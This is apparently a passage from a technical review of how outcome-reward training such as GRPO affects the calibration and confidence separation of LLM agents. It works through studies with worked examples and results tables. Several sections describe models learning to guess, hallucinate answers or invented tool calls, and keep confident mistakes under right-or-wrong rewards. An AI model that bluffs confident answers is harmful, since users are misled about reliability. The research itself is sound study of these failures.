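The last term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between agents of different accuracy. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so reporting 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so the equivalent constant would have scored 0.208. Relative to these baselines, the volunteer's reported confidence lowered the score by half and Gemini's lowered it by 28%, but Gemini's higher accuracy made the final scores nearly equal.

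### Why rescaling cannot restore separation

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. It converts each confidence c to log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), divides by a constant T fitted on separate data, and converts the result back to a confidence. With T = 4, the confidences in the second row of the table become 0.68 and 0.63. ECE falls from 0.33 to 0.06, while AUROC stays at 1.

Temperature scaling cannot change AUROC, because dividing all log-odds by the same positive number and converting them to probabilities keeps the decisions in the same order. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that AUROC is unchanged under any strictly increasing function. The proof also covers the reversed agent, whose AUROC would remain at 0. In *Safety-Flag*, fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing which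 items looked doubtful.

The argument requires a single number per decision. With three or more options, rescaling the probabilities can change which situation has the higher top probability. Suppose a model gives calling a tool, answering and asking probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% in one situation, and 63%, 18.5% and 18.5% in another. Rescaling with T = 2 leaves the top probability at 50% in the first situation but lowers it to 48% in the second.

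Functions that flatten part of the scale can also change AUROC, because they create ties. Lin and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 8B agent in ALFWorld how likely it was to succeed, and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, worse than guessing. They then fitted isotonic regression, which finds the best non-decreasing map from stated to actual success rates. Calibration error fell below 0.001 and AUROC rose to 0.498, but only because the map had flattened the forecasts to nearly a constant, like those of the agent that always reports 60%.

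If outcome rewards only make an agent uniformly overconfident, a developer can correct this after training by fitting one number to a few hundred labeled decisions. Rescaling the same signal can't restore separation, however, once the agent is as confident in its wrong decisions as in its right ones.

### Four ways to compare episodes

In a long episode, a researcher usually knows only whether the whole attempt succeeded, so every step gets that label. A high AUROC can then have several causes, including differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose an agent tries an easy task and a hard one four times each. It succeeds three times at the easy task, always reporting 80% confidence, and once at the hard task, always reporting 30%. Over all 16 pairs of a success and a failure, AUROC is 0.75, even though the agent's confidence does not distinguish successes from failures within either task.

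Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates the causes by restricting which steps may be compared:

- Pooled: any step of a successful attempt against any step of a failed one, across all tasks.
- Between-task: the same pairs, but with each step's confidence replaced by the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks count.
- Within-task: steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks that have both.
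- Depth-matched: as within-task, but only between steps with the same position in their episodes.

In the example, the between-task value is 0.75 and the within-task value is 0.5. The between-task value is below 1, even though the agent ranks the two tasks correctly, because pairs from the same task count as ties.

Failed attempts often run until the step limit, so most late steps belong to failures. To control for position, Hathidara also computes each comparison for a baseline that uses only the step number and gives later steps lower confidence. These are the results for an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on 128 ALFWorld tasks.

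| Comparison | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.740 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.884 |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.651 |
| Depth-matched | not reported | 0.633 |
| Step number alone, pooled | 0.499 | 0.817 |

The agent's confidence has a pooled AUROC of 0.740, below the 0.817 from counting steps alone. In the first three steps, where the step count doesn't help, confidence mostly separates easy tasks from hard ones. It only slightly separates successful from failed attempts at the same task, and this estimate is rough because only 20 tasks had both outcomes. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the within-task AUROC for the first three steps was 0.456, no better than chance.

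The appropriate comparison depends on the use. A between-task signal is enough to decide which tasks to hand to a person, but deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again requires within-task skill.

### Confidence before and at the end

Large models can judge their own finished attempts well. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three sets of hard research questions. Each agent could search the web and visit pages, with up to 80 tool calls, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The final rating separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 pairs of model and benchmark, with a range of 0.74 to 0.92.

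Token probabilities did less well than stated confidence. The perplexity of the final step had an average AUROC of about 0.67 over the same pairs, and for some it was close to 0.5. Li and colleagues also computed agreement among eight attempts for two of the models. Agreement came closer to stated confidence but beat it only on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions.

The final-step confidence is also a real example of good separation with poor calibration. Its mean was 65%, far above the share of correct answers, and its ECE was 0.34.

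Earlier in the episode, the signals are poor predictors of the result. None had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and none reached 0.70 at the 90% point. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and combining five signals in a trained classifier did not help at any point.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, 87% of attempts contained an explicit change, such as trying a different approach, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt. Confidence in an abandoned search has little to do with the eventual answer. For one model, GLM-4.7, they sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared AUROC just before the last change and five steps after it. It rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard tasks, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77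 on easy ones, so differences in difficulty don't explain the whole rise.

The wording of the question is a more serious concern. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find valuable information, and an agent can be right to expect a useful search in an attempt that later fails. Li and colleagues saw the same weak start and sharp rise with two other prompts that asked about reaching the correct answer, but they tested these with only one model and two benchmarks. The AUROC of 0.85 also compares attempts at different tasks, so some of it probably comes from agents recognizing hard questions.

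The pattern is weaker in programming. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands on a computer, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Commands change files, so a programming agent cannot drop a bad start as easily as a search agent can, and programming agents changed direction less often.

The record of an agent's attempt may reveal a failing search earlier than the agent's own confidence does. Li and colleagues used a second model, GLM-5.1, to monitor GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp attempts for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

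They also tested two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent pause and reconsider during the attempt, and the other restarted the task if the final confidence was below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

### Stated forecasts against a step counter

Lin and colleagues asked their agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed, which avoids the ambiguity in Li and colleagues' main prompt. They compared these forecasts with the product of the agent's confidence in each step so far, and with a simple model that used only the number of steps taken. The tasks came from ALFWorld and from HotpotQA, where the agent looks up articles to answer a question. The table gives the pooled AUROC.

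| Task and model | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step count separated successes from failures clearly better than the stated forecast did for both models. The Qwen agent averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time, so a long episode is itself a sign of likely failure. HotpotQA episodes are short, and the differences there are too small to be reliable. On the same questions, forecasts from the commercial model Gemini 3.1 Pro separated successes from failures better than the step count, which was no better than guessing. But Gemini's forecasts had twice the calibration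 error of the 32-billion-parameter model's, although it answered more questions correctly.

In ALFWorld, the product of step confidences did much better than the direct forecast. This may be partly mechanical, because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step and so also reflects the number of steps.

All the agents' forecasts became more overconfident as episodes went on. In ALFWorld, the Qwen agent's signed gap rose from −0.12 in the first ten steps to +0.42 in the last ten, and Llama's rose from +0.30 to +0.83. Averaging over the whole episode can hide this drift, because early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence. On HotpotQA, isotonic regression reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

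## Why an outcome reward could leave confident mistakes

Rescaling can repair an agent's calibration after training but not its separation, so it matters which of the two an outcome reward damages. Zhou and colleagues argue that it damages separation. In their account, reinforcement learning makes the model more confident in the actions it rewards, the model's confidence in wrong actions rises too, and training then does little to correct the confident mistakes. They support this with measurements, not a derivation. Deriving it would require five premises, which other papers supply separately, mostly for question answering and mathematics. Each premise has an objection that limits it.

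### A lucky guess earns full marks and "I don't know" earns nothing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that if a test marks every answer right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. Abstaining always scores 0, while at least one of the possible answers has some chance of being right. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average.

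A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then an answer that is right with probability p is worth

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the penalty must be

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. Giving a reward of t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

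Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four commercial models, using 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four. Stating the penalty in the question had limited effect. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

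That analysis concerns tests, but Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the same complaint about training. A right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a known answer, and an abstention the same score as an error. There is some evidence that the choice of reward matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to training and reports that its size controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty also fixes the confidence threshold, so a developer who wants several thresholds has to train several models.

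The premise is weaker for tool decisions. When2Call treats asking the user, or admitting that no tool fits, as the right action in many situations, so a right-or-wrong reward based on its labels gives credit for those actions in those situations. But an agent that can't decide between calling a tool and asking still gets no credit for expressing that uncertainty.

But the reward gives no credit for certainty either. Suppose the agent writes a confidence number after its answer. Two attempts with the same answer earn the same reward, whether they state 30% or 90%. For any given answer, the updates to the probabilities of the possible numbers average out to zero. The numbers can still drift, because the model uses the same weights for everything it writes, but the reward does not favor higher or lower ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that a correctness reward does not produce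 calibration, so developers have to train for it.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy and calibration conflict. It proves that, for an overconfident model that tends to be more confident when it is right, an update toward higher accuracy also raises average confidence. However, the calculation holds the accuracy target constant, while in training accuracy rises along with confidence. Suppose the model states 90% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. At 50% accuracy, its mean confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 80% without changing those two numbers, mean confidence is 88%, only 8 points too high.

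### Once all attempts agree, a mistake gets no correction

Outcome training sharpens the policy by concentrating probability on the responses that earned rewards. Where only one action is right, the policy's probability on that action has to approach 1 for the policy to approach the highest possible accuracy. Where two responses are correct, a policy can split its probability between them and still earn a reward of 1 every time. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that, unless the training objective includes a term that preserves randomness, any policy with the highest possible accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response.

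Sharpening does no harm while it favors the right action, but it becomes a problem when an agent is already almost certain of a wrong one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove a bound for choices made with a softmax, the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities. If one option has probability 1 − ε and the options' expected rewards differ by at most 1, the total gradient on the scores is at most 2ε. They apply this to confidence numbers, but the algebra is the same for a choice between calling a tool and answering. If there are two options and one is right, the total gradient is 2ε(1 − ε), which is 0.5 when the options are equally likely and about 0.02 when the right one has a probability of 1%.

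Sampling also makes confident mistakes harder to correct. Zhou and colleagues trained with groups of four attempts, and a correct action with a probability of 1% appears in only 4% of such groups. In the other 96%, all four attempts make the same mistake, and the group contributes nothing to the update.

All this explains why a confident mistake lasts, but not how it arises. In a mixed group, training also makes the failures less likely. As long as the right action has any probability, the average update from that situation favors it, though progress can be very slow. With small, exact updates on a choice between two actions, raising the right action's probability from 1% to 50% takes about eight times as long as raising it from 10% to 50%.

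The certainty may already be present in the model before reinforcement learning. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on commonsense questions and content moderation. In 95% to almost 100% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Training with GRPO barely changed this. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning could not fix the overconfidence because the models produced almost no responses with lower confidence for it to reinforce.

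They then swapped the model's reasoning for reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model was again almost certain of it. This suggests that the decision token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, and that the uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes. Separate attempts at the same question can therefore reach different decisions, each with near certainty, which gives GRPO a mixed group to learn from. The probability of the decision token was therefore a poor warning signal even before any training with a reward.

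### Habits spread from one situation to another

A model uses the same weights in every situation, so a reward earned in one changes its behavior in others. An extreme case shows what this can do. Suppose an agent calls a tool with the same probability p whatever the request, and otherwise answers directly. Calling is right in 80% of situations and answering in the other 20%. The expected reward is

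0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

This grows with p, so training drives p to 1. Wrong calls lose probability in the situations where they occur, but right calls are four times as common and outweigh them. The table shows the agent starting from p = 0.6, with confidence measured as the probability of the chosen action.

| Probability of calling | Decisions that are right | ECE | AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
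| 0.6 | 56% | 0.20 | 0.79 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0 | 0.72 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 0.10 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 100% |

At the start of training, the agent's tool calls have a confidence of 0.6 and are mostly right, while its direct answers have a confidence of 0.4 and are mostly wrong. By the end, it calls the tool every time with a confidence of 1, whether the call is right or wrong. Accuracy improves throughout, but ECE is the same before and after training, so a check of calibration alone would miss the change.

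Real agents can use the request to decide whether to call a tool. An agent that could set a separate probability for each situation would learn to call a tool where that is right and answer directly elsewhere, so it would make no mistakes. Even partly distinguishing these situations protects confidence separation. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.9 probability of calling where a call is right and 0.6 where it is wrong, and training multiplies the odds by ten in both cases. The probabilities become 0.99 and 0.94. Wrong calls are now far too confident, but they still rank below right ones.

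Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect that real agents blur such situations to some extent. A model's scores vary continuously with its input, so extreme certainty on one input extends to similar inputs, where the right response may be different. For example, a request for a student's record reads almost the same with or without the ID number, but the agent should call the tool if the number is included and ask for the number if it is missing. However, continuity doesn't determine how far the certainty extends, and a large network's scores can change sharply when one detail is missing.

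The mix of training tasks also matters. If calling is right in a fraction q of the situations, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of 2q − 1. When q is one half, this rate is zero, so the expected reward doesn't push the one-number agent toward either action.

### A lucky success also reinforces its bad turns

The agent set a support ticket's priority without ever getting the character counts, but the priority happened to be right. If the reward depends only on the ticket, that episode receives the full reward. If its group also contains failures, GRPO then reinforces the whole episode, including the unsupported update.

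Over many attempts, lucky successes do not give the bad turn an advantage on average. Suppose guessing the priority works half the time, counting first works 95% of the time, and attempts are split evenly between the two. The mean reward is 0.725, but guesses earn only 0.5 on average, so training discourages guessing even though it reinforces individual lucky guesses. Small groups add some noise, but with two attempts of each kind, the guesses earn more in total only about 3% of the time.

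An outcome reward creates a lasting bias when its check can't detect the bad turn. If nearly all the files in the training tasks are short, the same priority is right whether or not the agent measures their length. Guessing then doesn't lower the reward, and training makes both supported and unsupported updates more certain.

This premise can't explain the loss of confidence separation that Zhou and colleagues report in their 4-billion-parameter model, because they trained it on single decisions. There were no earlier turns for a lucky outcome to reinforce.

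### Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates forecasts

The remaining premise concerns GRPO itself. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had models forecast the probability of events whose outcomes are partly random. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so in principle it should produce calibrated forecasts.

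Dividing by the group's standard deviation defeats it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts of 70% and two of 90%.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward | Average advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 | +0.4 |

A forecast of 0.9 earns slightly more reward than a forecast of the true probability, 0.7, in 70% of cases and much less in the other 30%, so its average reward is lower. But after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the better forecasts in a group always get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1, however much their rewards differ. The forecast of 0.9 then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so GRPO reinforces it over the true probability.

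Bereket and Leskovec derive the general form. Write r₁ and r₀ for a forecast's reward when the event does and doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ for the average rewards in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ for the typical standard deviations within a group. For an event with probability p, the average advantage is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀

Without the two divisors, this would be the true advantage. When the forecasts cluster above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. More extreme forecasts increase this imbalance, which in turn makes the forecasts more extreme.

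They tested this by comparing GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division, PPO, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts in the group and doesn't divide. The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random success rate. The "model" only chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B forecast whether suppressing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell, with real laboratory results as the outcomes.

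| Method | ECE, artificial | AUROC, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial questions, GRPO gave the lowest available forecast to every category with a true rate below 50% and the highest to every category above it. All four methods were about equally accurate at putting forecasts on the right side of 50%, scoring 75% on the artificial questions and 67% to 68% on the genes. AUROC here compares cases where the event happened with cases where it didn't. It fell on the artificial questions because GRPO gave a category with a 55% rate the same forecast as one with a 95% rate, creating ties. Clipping did not change these results.

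The experiments are convincing, but they don't use a right-or-wrong reward. With such a reward, every success in a mixed group has a positive advantage and every failure a negative one, whatever the divisor, so an action that succeeds more often still has a higher average advantage. The division changes the relative weight of different tasks, but within one task it can't reverse the preference between two actions the way it does between the two forecasts. The division is therefore a bigger danger for rewards that score a stated probability, including some proposed remedies for overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec calculate that a reward based on the Brier score has the same bias, but they did not train a model on it.

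### Sharpening alone keeps the order

Suppose an agent is right in 90% of the decisions it makes with a confidence of 0.9, and in 60% of those it makes with 0.6. Training then doubles the log-odds of every confidence, which moves 0.9 to about 0.99 and 0.6 to about 0.69. Calibration is now worse, because both confidences are about nine points too high. But this change is temperature scaling in reverse, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, and a developer could undo it by halving the log-odds.

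Stronger sharpening preserves the order of the confidences, but rounding or binning can then hide it. Multiplying the log-odds by 32 takes both confidences above 0.99999. An AUROC computed from the exact probabilities would not change, but on a scale from 0 to 100 both confidences would round to 100. They would also fall into the same histogram bin, so sharpening alone can increase the overlap that Zhou and colleagues measure.

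Damani and colleagues found that a model's confidence can still help rank correct answers above wrong ones even when nearly all its confidence scores are very high. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with a right-or-wrong reward and used the average probability of its answer tokens as its confidence. ECE was 0.36 because the model was almost always close to certain, but AUROC was 0.72. When they asked the same model to state its confidence, AUROC was 0.50.

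Sharpening should therefore harm calibration but not separation. Giving full marks for correct guesses should lead to more wrong answers, and to overconfidence if the agent's confidence doesn't fall to match, but the agent can still assign a guess a lower probability than a known fact. A user who sees only whether the agent answers or abstains does lose a signal, because the agent stops abstaining. Dividing by the standard deviation should harm both calibration and separation, but only where the reward scores a forecast.

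A plain outcome reward erodes separation only if it strengthens wrong decisions along with right ones. This can happen when the agent doesn't distinguish between situations that need different actions, or when the check passes unsupported turns as readily as supported ones. Unanimous groups then keep the mistakes in place. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't by itself create either condition. The first depends on the model and the mix of training tasks, and the second depends on what the check covers.

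## What has been measured during training

To show that training erodes confidence separation, researchers need to measure the same model before and after training. Zhou and colleagues did this for tool decisions, using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the When2Call training set. The overlap between the perplexity distributions of the model's right and wrong decisions rose from 34.50% to 70.21%.

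### What the overlap means

Zhou and colleagues describe these figures in two ways. Their introduction calls them the proportion of cases with a wrong decision but low uncertainty. Their results section defines them as the area that the two distributions share, divided by the area that they cover together:

overlap = (right ∩ wrong) / (right ∪ wrong)

The 70.21% figure is the overlap, not the share of mistakes that were confident, and the two can differ completely. If all decisions, right and wrong, have the same high perplexity, the overlap is 100% but no mistake is confident. The overlap can also be 0% when every mistake is confident, which happens if all the wrong decisions have low perplexity and all the right ones have high perplexity.

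Dividing by the combined area also gives lower numbers than adding up the smaller share at each perplexity level. If each distribution has a total area of 1, the two figures correspond to about 51% and 82% on that simpler measure.

The increase in overlap suggests lost separation, but two other effects could contribute. Sharpening can raise the overlap by itself. Training also changes which decisions are wrong. If an agent makes 20 uncertain mistakes and 20 confident ones, and training corrects only the uncertain ones, the remaining mistakes are all confident, although the agent's confidence in them never changed.

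Accuracy on When2Call rose only from 69% to 72%, but the kinds of mistakes changed. On questions that came with no tools, the share of tool calls fell from 41% to 6%. False direct answers rose from 17% to 25%. The trained agent also did worse on longer tasks. Its success rate in BFCL-V4's multi-turn conversations fell from 52% to 23%, and its ToolSandbox score fell from 53 to 39. The agent seems to have learned to call tools less often in general.

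The scores in this run match a version of Zhou and colleagues' reward without its uncertainty term, which grades single decisions, so the run did not use a plain outcome reward. This version gives 3 points for the right action, 2 for a near miss and 1 for any other action, plus points for the format and content of the response. Answering directly when a tool call was needed counts as a near miss.

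This partial credit can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the agent should call a tool, but it asks the user a question in three of its four attempts and makes up an answer in the fourth. The rewards for the action alone are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so GRPO gives the made-up answer an advantage of +1.73. But partial credit can't fully explain the confident mistakes, because the reward with the uncertainty term also gives partial credit, and the overlap after training with it was only 35.29%.

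### Search and code have opposite effects

*The Confidence Dichotomy* compares confidence on the same questions, so changes in which questions the model gets wrong don't affect the comparison. Its pilot study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, without a tool, with a tool but no extra training, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The table gives the model's mean stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

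| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

NQ and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and the other three sets contain math problems. Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with a code interpreter. The differences between the first and last conditions were statistically significant.

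Training caused only part of each change. On NQ, confidence rose by 0.069, of which 0.022 came from giving the model the tool and 0.047 from training it. On HotpotQA, the two steps contributed about equally. On AIME 2025 and MATH-500, more than two thirds of the fall happened before training.

The paper attributes the contrast to differences in feedback. A failed program returns an error message, while a search engine usually returns passages whether or not they answer the question. The agent may then assume that searching was enough of a check, and mistake passages that share words with the question for evidence.

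This is plausible, but the pilot study didn't test it separately. The search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved mathematics problems, and the two groups used different training recipes. Either difference could have affected confidence. A better test would keep the questions and the training the same and hide the interpreter's error messages from some of the agents.

Lower confidence in mistakes also doesn't imply good separation. After training, the code agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.489 on AIME 2024, no better than guessing, and an ECE of 0.692. The search agent's AUROC on NQ was 0.600. The paper gives no AUROC from before training, so the pilot study shows that overconfidence changed but not whether separation did.

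### Better calibration with worse separation

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on mathematics problems. During training, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

These curves show the model becoming more certain, but they don't fit the paper's other results. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The trained model solved 42.5% of AIME 2024 problems, so a mean confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.555. The reported ECE is 0.370 for token probabilities and 0.515 for stated confidence. The curves must therefore come from different answers or a different measure of confidence.

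The before-and-after scores are more informative. The table gives the AUROC of two signals on five sets of mathematics problems, with averages calculated from the five scores.

| Problems | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.743 | 0.726 | 0.566 | 0.475 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.750 | 0.736 | 0.674 | 0.556 |
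| AIME 2025 | 0.796 | 0.742 | 0.612 | 0.568 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.832 | 0.850 | 0.567 | 0.519 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.544 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers only weakly before training and hardly at all afterward. Separation by token probabilities declined much less. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since each AIME set has only 30 problems. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes a similar pattern, in which stated confidence after GRPO clusters on a few values that right and wrong answers share.

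Calibration improved over the same training run. Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 for token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence. Average accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for both, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. A developer looking only at ECE would conclude that training had made the model's confidence more useful.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as worse calibration. They argue that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, so they also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, average PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, PCE can't exceed ECE, yet here it does, presumably because the calculation averages only over answers in the overconfident bins. PCE can then rise when mildly overconfident bins drop out of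 the average, even if the remaining bins don't change.

After similar training on programming tasks, separation improved instead. AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.693 and from 0.659 to 0.788 on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and from 0.802 to 0.821 on HumanEval+. Accuracy also rose on all three benchmarks. An outcome reward therefore doesn't always erode separation, even with the same model and algorithm.

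### Right and wrong answers to the same question

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used perplexity to measure confidence. They computed AUROC only between right and wrong answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect it.

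During GRPO training, accuracy rose steadily while the AUROC within questions fell. On AIME 2025, the AUROC ended at 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.54 for the larger one, which is close to no separation. The paper plots the decline but doesn't give the starting values. Training with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the probabilities of whole responses, led to a similar decline.

The final values come from few questions, because only a question with both right and wrong answers can contribute. Higher values are possible on the same test, however. A variant of GRPO that Wang and colleagues designed to preserve separation ended at 0.78 and 0.79.

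This is the most direct evidence of lost separation. Wang and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found in forecasts can't have caused the decline.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which is minus the logarithm of its perplexity, and let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For small updates, GRPO without the division moves the weights in the direction that increases the average of

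(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) × (R₁ − R₂)

over pairs of sampled answers to the same question. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer contribute, and each contributes the right answer's ℓ minus the wrong answer's. GRPO therefore increases the average size of this gap, whereas AUROC depends only on whether each gap is positive.

Suppose there are two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the gaps are 1.0 and 0.1. The average gap is 0.55 and AUROC is 1. If training changes the gaps to 2.0 and −0.3, the average rises to 0.85 because the gain on the first question outweighs the reversal on the second, but AUROC falls to 0.5.

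The proof shows that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve AUROC, not that AUROC must fall, although the paper's abstract says that the method "inevitably misaligns" training with calibration. On average, the update still favors right answers over wrong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that AUROC fell in the experiment because GRPO overfits easy examples, which lowers the perplexity of right and wrong answers together, but this interpretation isn't part of the proof.

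### Supervised training as a comparison

Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with supervised training for teaching models to make decisions. In supervised training, the model learns to predict the right answer from labeled examples. They used three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, then tested it on that dataset and on a second, unfamiliar one. This gives 12 combinations of trained model and test, and the table shows the averages.

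| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.1% | 18.2 points |
| Supervised training | 83.2% | 6.3 points |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 13.3 points |

GRPO improved calibration in all 12 cases, but supervised training improved it more, including on the unfamiliar datasets. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's improvement to higher accuracy. Their results support this, since estimated mean confidence was between 97% and 99% before training and between 98% and 100% after GRPO. The estimate is accuracy plus ECE, which equals mean confidence when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

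GRPO therefore reduced the model's mistakes but left its overconfidence in place. The experiment compares only accuracy and ECE, so it doesn't show whether confidence separation changed.

The models in this comparison also differ in more than their training method, because those trained with GRPO reason before they decide, while the supervised models give their decision directly. The experiment with swapped reasoning showed that a decision token that follows reasoning almost always has a probability near 1. Some of the difference in ECE may therefore come from measuring confidence after reasoning rather than from the reward.

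### More invented tool calls

Yin and colleagues used their test, which withholds the tool each request needs, to measure what agents do rather than how confident they are. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of tool-use tasks. One version of the training required the agent to reason before calling a tool, while the other had it call tools without a reasoning step.

| Training | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
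|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
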